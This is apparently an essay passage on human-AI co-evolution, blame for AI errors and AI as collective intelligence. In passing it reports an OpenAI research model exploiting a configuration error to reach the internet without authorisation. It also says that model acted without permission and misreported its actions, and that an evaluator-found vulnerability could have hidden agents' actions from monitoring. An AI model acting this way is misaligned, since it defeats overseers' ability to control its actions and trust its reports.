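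OpenAI's own staff made the decisions in both cases. They judged that the model was not good enough to release, and they decided when to stop training, what counted as a repair and when to resume. None of these reports mentions a government order, and users had no part in the decisions. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

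So at least one company can halt its own projects, which refutes the claim that nobody has any control. But OpenAI chose to stop, and the episode doesn't show that anyone else could have forced it to. Nor does an eleven-day pause show whether OpenAI could sustain a year-long one while its rivals carried on. The company cancelled a release but did not change direction, since it expects its future models to be even more capable than the one it shelved.

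Stopping a project is also different from controlling the system inside it. OpenAI paused because a model had done something it was not allowed to do, and the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It could end a training run after the fact, but it had not been able to keep every agent within its limits during the run.

### Releasing AI so that society can adapt

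OpenAI also uses co-evolution to argue for releasing models. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* concerns artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan in advance, so it proposed to release weaker systems first and learn from what happened. People would see the benefits and harms for themselves, governments would have time to write rules, and the economy could adjust. A gradual transition would allow "society and AI to co-evolve" and let people work out what they wanted while the stakes were fairly low. The alternative was to develop a very powerful system in private and have only one chance to get it right.

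In the same document, OpenAI set limits on this policy. It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits. It also favoured independent audits before release and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

OpenAI's description of co-evolution has shifted somewhat. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that one reason for launching products "early and often" was to give society and the technology time to co-evolve. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says instead that society "finds ways" to co-evolve. A company has much less reason to wait for society to adapt if society reliably does so by itself. But OpenAI didn't draw this conclusion. In the same document, it asks whether the whole field should slow down as systems approach the ability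 to improve themselves, and it doubts that ordinary regulation would suffice if superintelligence arrived quickly.

In OpenAI's most recent plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say that powerful systems must remain under human control and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. People would still decide "what is worth doing". Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow the development of the most advanced AI when safety work or society needs to catch up. Their first goal, though, is to build an automated AI researcher, and they believe that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. Faster research would leave society less time between one system and the next. They say that this makes public coordination more important, but OpenAI can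 pursue the automated researcher alone and would need others to create the international organisation.

Gradual release has advantages. Outside researchers could measure how often chatbots flatter their users only because companies had made the chatbots available. But people have to learn the lessons before the next system is released, and somebody has to be able to act on them. The company sets the pace of release and has an interest in moving fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from products in use fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to want someone other than OpenAI to check the argument for gradual release, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

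The events of September show another limit of gradual release, which prepares people only for systems they can use. The model that reached the internet was a research model, and it caused trouble during training, so nobody outside the company could have adapted to it beforehand.

### Human development as a goal

OpenAI treats people mainly as a society that has to adjust. In a position paper still in preparation, *Human Evolution Should be Treated as a Goal in Human-AI Co-Evolution*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that human improvement should be a goal in itself and not just a means to better AI. They use "evolution" to mean learning to use AI well, not a change in human biology.

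Li and colleagues divide the use of AI into four phases according to how much people delegate. In the first, AI is a tool that answers questions, such as how a piece of software works. The person still does the job and needs critical thinking to judge the answers. In the second, AI is an assistant that drafts parts of the work. She checks and combines the drafts, so she needs enough expertise to evaluate them. In the third, AI is an executor. She hands over a whole task, such as rewriting a company's service in another programming language, and has to monitor a process she isn't carrying out. In the fourth, which they describe as forward-looking, AI is an organisation in which one agent assigns work to many others and reviews it, while the human sets the rules before the system starts.

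In their collection of research on each phase, Li and colleagues list 128 works on tools and assistants but only 63 on executors and organisations, so the literature is thinner where people do less of the work themselves. This change is already under way in programming, where *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a shift towards people defining goals, evaluating results and stepping in when necessary, while AI agents carry out more of the work.

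But each phase requires judgement that people used to acquire by doing the work. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) says that delegation allocates both current work and opportunities to learn. If a trainee accountant lets an agent reconcile the firm's bank statements, the firm gets its books on time, but the trainee may never learn to recognise a suspicious entry. Ten years later, when she has to check the agent's work, she may not be able to tell whether the books are accurate.

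Delegating a task may give people less practice in doing it, but it may also develop their skill in supervising it and can free them to learn something more valuable. *Adaptive Complementarity* therefore distinguishes what a person can do, how dependent she has become and how much she delegates. These can change separately, so an experienced accountant might delegate nearly everything and still be able to take over if the agent failed, while a beginner who delegates half as much might be unable to do the work without it.

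If companies value human skill only because AI still needs supervision, they lose their reason to train people once AI can supervise itself. A company that treats human development as a goal in itself would keep some work for trainees even when an agent could do it faster. Li and colleagues give a reason to want such companies, but the phases don't cover who would pay for the slower work.

### Conditional mutualism under governance

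Somyajit Chakraborty makes a more elaborate proposal, conditional mutualism, in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*. He thinks obedience is the wrong ideal because instructions can be incomplete or conflict with what other people want, so even a perfectly obedient machine may be unsafe. He takes from ecology only the point that mutualism rarely lasts by default and can turn into exploitation when one side can shift its burdens onto the other. He doesn't claim that AI is a species.

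The "conditional" part therefore covers the circumstances in which both sides keep benefiting. People get memory, prediction and physical help from AI, while AI systems depend on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. Governance is supposed to keep this exchange from going wrong through staged release, monitoring while a system runs, audits and ways to undo a change. Chakraborty summarises the aim in a formula:

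J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC.

Here S is safety, U is usefulness to both sides, R is reversibility, D is the freedom of the parties to develop within limits, and C is the risk of conflict. The Greek letters are weights for how much each quantity matters. A good arrangement has a high J.

In Chakraborty's simulations, well-governed systems reached a high level of coexistence with almost no domination by either side. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, to an arrangement with few benefits that neither side could leave, or to too little freedom to develop. However, the model assumes that governance makes coexistence more stable. The simulations work out the consequences of that and the model's other assumptions, so they can't show that a real regulator or company would have the same effect.

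The formula also leaves open the central political question of who chooses the weights. Suppose they all equal 1. A change that raises usefulness by 3 points and lowers reversibility by 2 then raises J by 1, so it counts as an improvement even though people will find it harder to undo. A society that valued reversibility highly would give it a larger weight or refuse to trade it at all, while a company with a product to sell might weigh the same change differently.

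Still, the proposal supplies useful tests. OpenAI's September pause did fairly well on reversibility, because the company stopped training and changed its systems. It did poorly on contestability, because someone who thought eleven days were too few had no obvious way to extend the pause.

### Automation or collaboration

All these proposals assume that people can influence what kind of AI gets built. Unger and Narayanan defend that assumption in their October 2026 essay, rejecting the idea that AI has an inner logic that leads to the automation of all human labour. They think research favours automation because of economic incentives and the intellectual culture of computer science, and that it could favour collaboration between people and AI instead. They do not oppose automation itself, and call it clearly good in some cases.

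Their best argument is a thought experiment about programming. Coding agents write source code, which programmers can read, question and change. This is possible partly because programmers have published huge collections of software with a record of each step in its development. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had trained coding agents to produce only finished programs in the form that machines run. The agents might be just as capable, but engineers could not work with them on the code, and Unger and Narayanan expect that the agents would replace engineers instead of amplifying their abilities. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public record of how people do the work. Whether a lawyer can follow and correct an AI system's reasoning may therefore depend on which records people choose to collect.

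Unger and Narayanan also propose changing how people and agents take turns. At present a person typically gives an agent a task, walks away and comes back to check the result, so she is "in the loop" only at the beginning and the end. Agents that responded quickly and accepted corrections while they worked would let her steer throughout. The essay reports that many programmers have lost their sense of absorption in the work since they began supervising agents, and complain of overload and burnout. Licklider's worry about people who remain in a system "more to help than to be helped" seems to apply to them fairly well.

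In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate teams of people and AI. Most evaluations measure how well an AI system performs on its own, which, they argue, makes replacing humans an implicit goal. In Lee's picture, benchmarks would be part of the sea that determines which boats survive, but people write the benchmarks and can change them.

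A direction can be technically possible but still hard to take. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting detailed records of how people work in order to automate it, so the same data can serve either automation or collaboration. They favour a market-driven approach and report that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation. That gives businesses a reason to change only as long as automation disappoints. If agents become reliable and cheap enough to work alone, a firm that still prefers collaboration may have to compete with firms that don't. A larger group, such as an industry or a state, would then have to make the choice.

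### Copilots and other partners

The words used for AI may affect who gets the blame when these arrangements fail. Nerlich's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, traces the spread of the prefix "co-" in talk about AI. GitHub, a platform for software developers, introduced Copilot in 2021 as a second programmer sitting beside the first. In aviation a copilot assists the pilot but is not in command, so the name suggested help without a loss of control. Microsoft later gave the name to a family of products and described one as a "companion". Other writers and companies added "co-intelligence", "co-worker" and, at Google DeepMind, "Co-Scientist".

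Nerlich argues that the prefix "co-" suggests that both parties share the task and the power to act, whereas an "assistant" is a subordinate and an "agent" acts with some independence. She thinks companies benefit from the ambiguity because they can emphasise autonomy to investors, who want to hear that AI does real intellectual work, and subordination to users and regulators, who want to hear that people remain in charge.

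Her analysis covers words and marketing, so it can show that "copilot" is ambiguous but not how the ambiguity affects anyone's judgement. It also applies well to "co-evolution", which a reader may well take to mean partnership. OpenAI's 2023 sentence mentioned society and AI but not the company that would decide what to build and when to release it.

### What happens when a sentence makes AI the agent

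Nerlich cites Petersen and Almor (2025), *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, as evidence that wording changes how people assign blame. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina to read a story in which "Dr. A.I.", a language model, recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. They analysed the answers of the 122 students who finished and could recall the story.

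Fifty-seven students read a version that described the AI as the agent. The AI "tried to provide" advice based on what it "knew" about users, and it "made an error". The other 65 read that a company had created the AI, that it "was designed to" give advice, and that it had generated a dangerous recommendation. Everyone then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, and reported how much experience they had with AI.

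On average, the wording made almost no difference. Students who read the agent version gave the AI 50 points and the company 72, compared with 49 and 69 in the other version. The company's average was slightly higher in the agent version, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor had predicted. They caution that the averages are not very informative because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, and they rely on a statistical model that also accounts for experience with AI. In this model, students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when they read the agent version, while more experienced students did not (p = 0.032). They also report that the agent version reduced the company's responsibility (p = 0.036), and more so among experienced students. The wording had no detectable effect on how much students blamed the patients.

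The result about the company matters most for accountability, but it is the least reliable because it contradicts the raw averages. The published coefficients for wording and for its interaction with experience also have opposite signs. That would normally mean the effect weakens or reverses as experience grows, but Petersen and Almor describe an effect that gets stronger. Experience itself made a much clearer difference. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI 60 points on average, compared with 34 from the most experienced quarter. But even the experienced students were mostly beginners, since the median experience rating in the whole sample was 10 out of 100.

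The two versions also differed in more than grammar. Words such as "tried" and "knew" attribute a mind to the AI, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of making the AI the subject of the sentence. It also used only one story. In a dissertation that included eye-tracking experiments, Petersen (2025) found that agent language can increase an AI system's perceived responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones.

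The way researchers ask about blame also affects the results. In a study by Joo, summarised in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw AI as having a human-like mind blamed it more. They blamed the company less only when they had to divide the blame among the parties, not when they rated each party separately. Part of the apparent shift may therefore come from the need to make the shares add up. However, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants for *Who’s to Blame?* and found in the last that blaming one party, human or machine, lowered the blame on the other. Across all three, the most important factor was which party had broken a norm.

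None of this tests the effect of calling AI a partner. Petersen and Almor quote a sentence about Microsoft's Copilot as an example of agent language, but no student in their experiment read about a copilot, a partner or co-evolution. Other researchers have introduced AI to participants as either a tool or a teammate, but they measured trust and team spirit, not blame. Someone who thinks of AI as a partner might let it take half the blame, or might feel more responsible for what it does. A fair test would describe the same accident with the AI as a tool, as an independent agent and as a partner. For each version, it would ask how much blame the company, the user and the regulator deserve, both separately and as shares of a total.

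### The trouble with "tool" and "takeover"

One remedy is to call AI a tool again. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that treating AI as a moral agent makes people forget that it is a tool built by people with their own interests, and so helps its creators evade responsibility. In 2024, for example, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but lost the case over false information the chatbot had given. Companies may try this defence whatever the public thinks of AI, and courts can reject it.

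But calling AI a tool can place responsibility on the user as easily as on the maker. If someone hits her thumb with a hammer, hardly anyone blames the manufacturer, because she chose where to swing it. A user of GPT-6.1 Astra would have been in a different position, because the model sometimes acted without permission and then misreported what it had done. Calling the model her tool would make her responsible for actions she hadn't chosen and didn't know about. The developer knew from its tests that the model did this, which the user would not have known.

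The word may also have less influence than its advocates hope. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which people regarded an AI driving assistant as just a tool but still held it partly responsible for what happened. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or only vibrated the steering wheel. A system's actions may affect these judgments more than the way it talks. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who considered an AI system's language model and its agentic component separately judged the agentic component to be the greater cause.

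Stories of an AI takeover, like the agent version of "Dr. A.I.", wrongly present the machine as the only actor. Press reports that OpenAI's models "escaped containment" describe something that happened, but they leave out who was running the models, in what environment and for what purpose. They can also make the process seem unstoppable, even though OpenAI halted its training for eleven days. A more complete report would include both what the system did and who could have prevented it: OpenAI was training a model in an environment with a configuration error, and the model used the error to reach the internet.

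## Why might AI count as an extension of collective intelligence?

Writers who dislike both the tool story and the takeover story often start from the fact that language models learn from text that millions of people wrote. On this view, someone who consults a chatbot is indirectly consulting those people. The argument that AI extends collective intelligence runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is largely collective and cumulative, because people build on what others have learned.
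2. Developers train large AI models on the record of what people have learned.
3. The models let people use that record in new ways.
4. AI therefore extends collective intelligence.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "extends" means. If it means that AI derives from human thought, the argument is strong, at least for language models. If it means that AI adds to what human groups can do, the argument would need evidence that groups with AI solve problems they couldn't solve before. If it means that AI is accountable to the people it draws on, the argument doesn't support it.

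### From language to large models

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, treat AI as the latest step in a long series. They hold that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Among primates, they say, intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Human language then made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet", in which knowledge builds up over generations without having to be worked out again. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored some of this intelligence in institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe keeping grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, but the system he worked in could do more than he could.

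In this account, a language model is a computational form of the same ratchet. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to resemble the growth of a city, with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

The history is good evidence that human intelligence is collective, but it is less clear that AI belongs at the end of the series. Writing and bureaucracy needed people at every step, because someone had to read the tablets and clerks had to run the offices. This gave people some control over the system, since scribes could refuse to work or tell others what the accounts contained. AI agents, by contrast, can read each other's messages and act on them. With a trillion agents there would be about 125 for every person, and Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds involved to be non-biological. They say that humans will remain in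 the loop, and they propose that AI systems in different institutions check one another, but they don't explain why the process would continue to need people.

### Prices, catalogues and cover letters

James Evans also co-wrote the best-known statement of the view, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI with inventions that social scientists have long studied. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or internet search, gives people access to what others know. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, coordinates people who may never meet by compressing what they know and want into something simple. For example, a baker can use the price of flour to decide how much to buy, without knowing the state of the harvest or the miller's fuel bill.

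Farrell and colleagues argue that large models both give people access to an enormous body of writing and reorganise it, for example by condensing ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot's personality makes this hard to see, but people have always passed on information through invented characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots their successors.

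When Farrell (2025) announced the article in his newsletter, a reader objected that it gave no evidence for its main category. Why should a language model count as a cultural and social technology when a steam engine doesn't? The article's implied answer is that models, markets and libraries process information from people, while an engine burns coal. But the reader is right that this is a matter of degree, since railways carried letters as well as coal. The label also doesn't show how much a technology will matter. Farrell and colleagues say that steam power had large cultural effects without being a cultural technology, and that Wikipedia, which is one, may have had limited effects.

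The article gives another reason to say that AI extends collective intelligence rather than replaces it. People perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and invent new goals, and cultural technologies pass on the results. If people stopped doing this, there would soon be nothing new to pass on. The article concedes that an artificial system could in principle do the same one day, but it judged in March 2025 that all such systems were still very far from these human capacities. The argument against replacement therefore depends on a claim about AI's abilities that can go out of date.

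### What a summary leaves out

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains what it means to call a model a summary. Every large organisation relies on coarse-grainings, the essay's term for simplified descriptions that keep some features of a complicated situation and discard the rest. Even macaques have one. Their signals of submission give the troop a rough shared record of who would beat whom, so they don't have to remember every fight. Human societies use prices, census categories and official statistics. A language model is a coarse-graining of the text in its training data, and an unusual one because people can question it in ordinary language.

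Such a summary is lossy, so nobody can recover the original from it. What it leaves out can determine who gains and who loses. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. This made trade much easier. But grain elevator owners could mix good grain with poor grain until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking scheme was robbing them.

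Language models lose information about rare cases because developers train them to do well on average, accepting worse results in those cases for better results in common ones. Suppose a town council asks a model to summarise a thousand comments on a new bus route. Nine hundred complain that the buses run late, and one points out that wheelchair users can't reach the new stop. The summary may report the delays correctly but omit the access problem. Farrell and Shalizi cite Daniel Berliner, who argues that learning about such unexpected problems is much of the reason for consulting the public.

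Their essay also describes cases where the summaries help. Branches of the US armed forces use different words for the same things, so they sometimes fail to coordinate. Farrell and Shalizi think language models could translate very well between these jargons, though a smooth translation might occasionally hide a real difference in how two branches work.

They use the same reasoning against people who expect artificial general intelligence to replace bureaucracy. Officials constantly have to weigh goals that have no common measure, as when the US War Production Board balanced military needs against civilian ones during the Second World War. An algorithm can find the best way to reach a target, but it can't find the best answer when people disagree about the target. Somebody has to settle such disagreements, which is a better reason for keeping people involved than the one Evans and colleagues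 give. But a government can still hand the decision to a model and treat the output as neutral.

### Language as a store of understanding

Phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, offers another argument for the claim that AI derives from human thought. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* summarises a paper by a Microsoft product manager who works on responsible AI and a professor at Linköping University in Sweden. The paper draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl and starts from perception. Someone who walks around a cup sees it as the same cup, and a listener recognises a melody even though each note fades. Words such as "round" and "larger than" express relations that people first met in experience like this. A model that learns how such words relate therefore picks up some of the structure that people found in the world.

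Wiltsche and Archer present a popular version of the argument that AI extends collective intelligence in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*. They argue that language, logic, maths and code allow thought to exist outside the organisms that produced it, and that AI continues this process.

The theory explains both why models are fluent and why they make things up. A person who is wrong about where she left her cup discovers the mistake when she finds the table empty. A language model continues patterns in text, and on this account nothing in the world corrects it. Microsoft's summary concludes that the builders of AI systems remain responsible for what the systems do and can't share that responsibility with a model.

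This description fits a model that has learned only from text and only writes, but it fits a coding agent less well. When an agent runs its program and receives an error message, the message is text, but its content depends on whether the program worked. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, which corrects them from outside the text too. Neither kind of correction is much like seeing a cup, but being answerable to the world seems to be a matter of degree.

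### Arguments inside a reasoning model

If human intelligence is social, a model trained on human writing might reason in a social way too. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for signs of this in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. On one chemistry problem, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote an objection to its own previous step and then considered another possibility. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but isn't a reasoning model, produced a single line of argument with no disagreement and reached the wrong answer.

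Kim and colleagues collected language models' answers to 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and other subjects. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to search the reasoning for four conversational behaviours: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to include a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to include a shift in perspective. For QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, the differences from its counterpart were 46 and 38 points.

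Kim and colleagues also used Gemini to estimate how many distinct voices each piece of reasoning contained, and found more varied personalities and expertise among the voices of the reasoning models. They checked Gemini's counts on transcripts of 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed, and the estimates closely tracked the true number of speakers (a rank correlation of 0.86). Because those debates did have several speakers, the check shows that Gemini can count voices where they exist, but it doesn't show that a reasoning model contains any.

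These findings show that reasoning models write in a more conversational style. To test whether this style helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separated this activity into 32,768 features, and chose one that tends to become active at words like "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and weakening it reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

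This is good evidence that the feature matters, but the feature may do more than make the text conversational. With it strengthened, the model also checked its result against the target almost six more times per puzzle. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy rose only about four percentage points more than with random features unrelated to conversation. Conversation in general seems to help a little, but expressions of surprise help much more, perhaps because they lead the model to check its work.

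In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the correct format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent over 250 training steps. Questions and conflicting views became more common, although the model wasn't rewarded for them. The researchers also first trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue group was right about 38 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the monologue group. A model without this initial training improved more slowly but eventually caught up with the dialogue group.

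Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, think it shows that models are rediscovering the social nature of good reasoning. But the small model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, in which people constantly ask questions, object and correct each other, so rewarding correct answers may simply have strengthened a pattern that was already there. This would be further evidence that AI derives from human thought, but it wouldn't show that all good reasoning has to be social.

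Evans and colleagues also write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of large reasoning models on hard problems, which is more than the study can support. Its causal experiments used small models on an arithmetic game and, in one case, on spotting false political headlines. For large models on hard problems, the study offers only a statistical analysis of the text they wrote. Kim and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that their training experiments used small models and simple tasks. They also take no side on whether the text represents a group or one mind imagining a discussion.

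The comparison with human groups is also limited because all the "voices" in a model's reasoning come from the same network with the same training. A hospital team often does better than any one of its members because they know different things. For instance, one nurse was with the patient overnight and another has read the test results. In a model's reasoning, no voice can add a fact that was unavailable to the others. One can correct another's mistakes, but all are likely to miss the same things.

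### Derived from people, useful to people, answerable to people

The Chicago grain grades show that a system can be an "extension" in one sense but not in another. The scheme depended entirely on what farmers had grown. It made a national market possible, so it added to what people could do together. But it wasn't accountable to the farmers, who were losing money and couldn't easily say why. Language models could likewise draw on millions of writers and help a great many users while giving the writers no say in how the models work.

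Help for individuals does not always help the group. If a chatbot improves one applicant's cover letter, she gains an advantage, and the employer may learn about a strength she would have left out. If all 200 applicants use the same chatbot, every letter improves, but the employer may find it harder to tell who writes well. Each applicant can draw on the experience of earlier letter writers, as Farrell and colleagues say, but applicants and employers as a group may become worse at matching people to jobs.

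The claim that AI derives from human thought also has exceptions. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was trained without human games. People did invent Go, write the program and decide that winning was the goal, but if that is enough to count as deriving from human thought, a steam engine counts too, and the claim no longer distinguishes AI from other technology. Today's reasoning models are an intermediate case, because they first learn from human text and developers then reward them for solving problems. The more their behaviour depends on the rewards, the less accurate it is to describe them as summaries of what people have written.

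A program that used no human examples can still teach people something, so AI does not have to derive from human thought to add to it. Deriving from human thought is also not enough, since a program trained on everybody's writing might only repeat what its users could have looked up.

### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

According to Microsoft's summary, language models do well on familiar patterns of reasoning but fail when they have to combine concepts in genuinely new ways, as its underlying theory predicts, and larger models have improved much more in fluency than in this ability. The summary calls this a "structural boundary" and not just an engineering problem, because models can extend patterns already in language but lack the contact with the world that produces new relations between concepts.

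Two sets of results from 2026 make this hard to maintain. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March, the highest score among leading models was 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

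FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra has now scored 97.6 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the first score is from the original 50 problems and the second is from a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) that it had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. However, the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

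On ARC-AGI-3, the foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair comparison with other models, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The gap of 37 percentage points between the two scores shows how much results can depend on the software people build around a model, which fits Microsoft's point that builders are responsible for how whole systems behave. Even so, a limit that moves this far in six months looks much more like an engineering problem than the claimed structural boundary.

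Defenders of the boundary could say that people designed these games and problems, and that the model only combined existing concepts to solve them. Solving a set problem is indeed different from deciding which problem is worth solving. But most human reasoning also recombines existing concepts, and AI systems have begun to produce new mathematics as well. If every success counts as an extension of familiar patterns, no test could reveal the boundary, so anyone who believes in it should say in advance what a model would have to do to cross it.

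Farrell and Shalizi make the more modest claim that models do worse in rare situations than in common ones, and these results do little to contradict it. A model could master an unfamiliar game if it had many attempts and clear signs of success, and still leave the inaccessible bus stop out of its summary. The council wouldn't notice the omission unless somebody read the comments.

### Can a technology also be an agent?

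Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large language models are no more intelligent agents than library catalogues are. Developers have since connected them to software for browsing the web, running programs and working through long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the model can work unsupervised. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

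Farrell and colleagues describe an intelligent agent as one that perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world and designs new goals. Current systems clearly act, and they revise their plans when something fails during a task. It is less clear whether they form new goals. When the OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet without authorisation, it may still have been pursuing the task it already had. A library catalogue does none of these things, so comparing such systems to one has become misleading, even if the comparison still suits a model that only answers questions.

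In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that large models are "self-motivated agents in the making". They cite research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. This is some evidence against the idea that a model would steadily pursue a hidden plan. It is less reassuring about human control, because an incoherent system with access to a company's servers can still do a lot of damage.

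AI may also be both a technology and an agent. A tax office is part of a bureaucracy, which is a social technology in Farrell and Shalizi's sense, but it also sends demands and imposes fines. Saying that it acts does not imply that it has a mind. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about corporations and states, which act collectively in ways that no single member fully controls. *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats AI as both a tool for groups and an actor that contributes directly to solutions.

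A model can be a summary of human culture, and developers can still build an agent out of it. This may explain how James Evans could be an author of both an article that calls talk of agents misconceived and a paper that predicts trillions of them. On that reading, "technology, not agent" describes only where the model comes from. People who supervise an agent also need to know what it can do without asking them and whether they can stop it.

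### Halpin's case against AI

Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, accepts much of the argument so far but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that large language models are statistical models of human language on the web. He also holds that the intelligence in AI comes from distributed cognition, or thought spread across many people and machines. But he thinks AI researchers have misunderstood this because they inherited the idea of an independent individual mind from Locke and Kant and set out to automate such a mind.

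Halpin's political objection is more serious. He argues that training data comes from surveillance and the capture of what people do, and that AI is meant both to replace people and to manage them in ways that preserve existing power relations. He therefore presents collective intelligence as the alternative to AI, and takes Licklider and Engelbart as models for using computers to connect human and non-human intelligence. Licklider fits this argument poorly because he expected the partnership between humans and computers to be temporary. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center similarly argues that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous instead of social, and tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. It offers Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as better examples.

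Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, appears on both sides of this dispute. According to Halpin, Simon connected his work on AI to a wider programme to perfect capitalism. Farrell and Shalizi take from him the idea that individual minds are limited, so people need institutions to cope with a complicated world. Both readings could be right, because someone who thinks individuals are limited may also want markets and firms to work better.

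Defenders of the extension view can agree with Halpin that a large model isn't an individual mind, since this is their central claim. They also recognise the economic conflict he describes. Farrell and colleagues say that writers and publishers need each other but have opposing interests, because each side gains when the other's work is cheap, and that centralised ownership of large models makes this conflict worse. They propose building institutions around the technology. Print eventually gained editors, peer review and libel law, and financial markets gained deposit insurance and regulators, but people had to fight for these over a long period.

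Farrell and Shalizi also give a reason to doubt that AI will be a very effective means of control. Central officials in China have long judged local ones by statistics such as economic growth, and local officials have responded by manipulating the numbers. If central officials rely on reports from language models instead, local officials can try to influence the documents that the models use. A model trained to avoid inconvenient subjects may also hide problems from the government that wanted it trained that way. But a ruler's failure to control people doesn't give those people control, and they may suffer from the mistakes in a bad summary without being able to correct them, as the Chicago farmers did.

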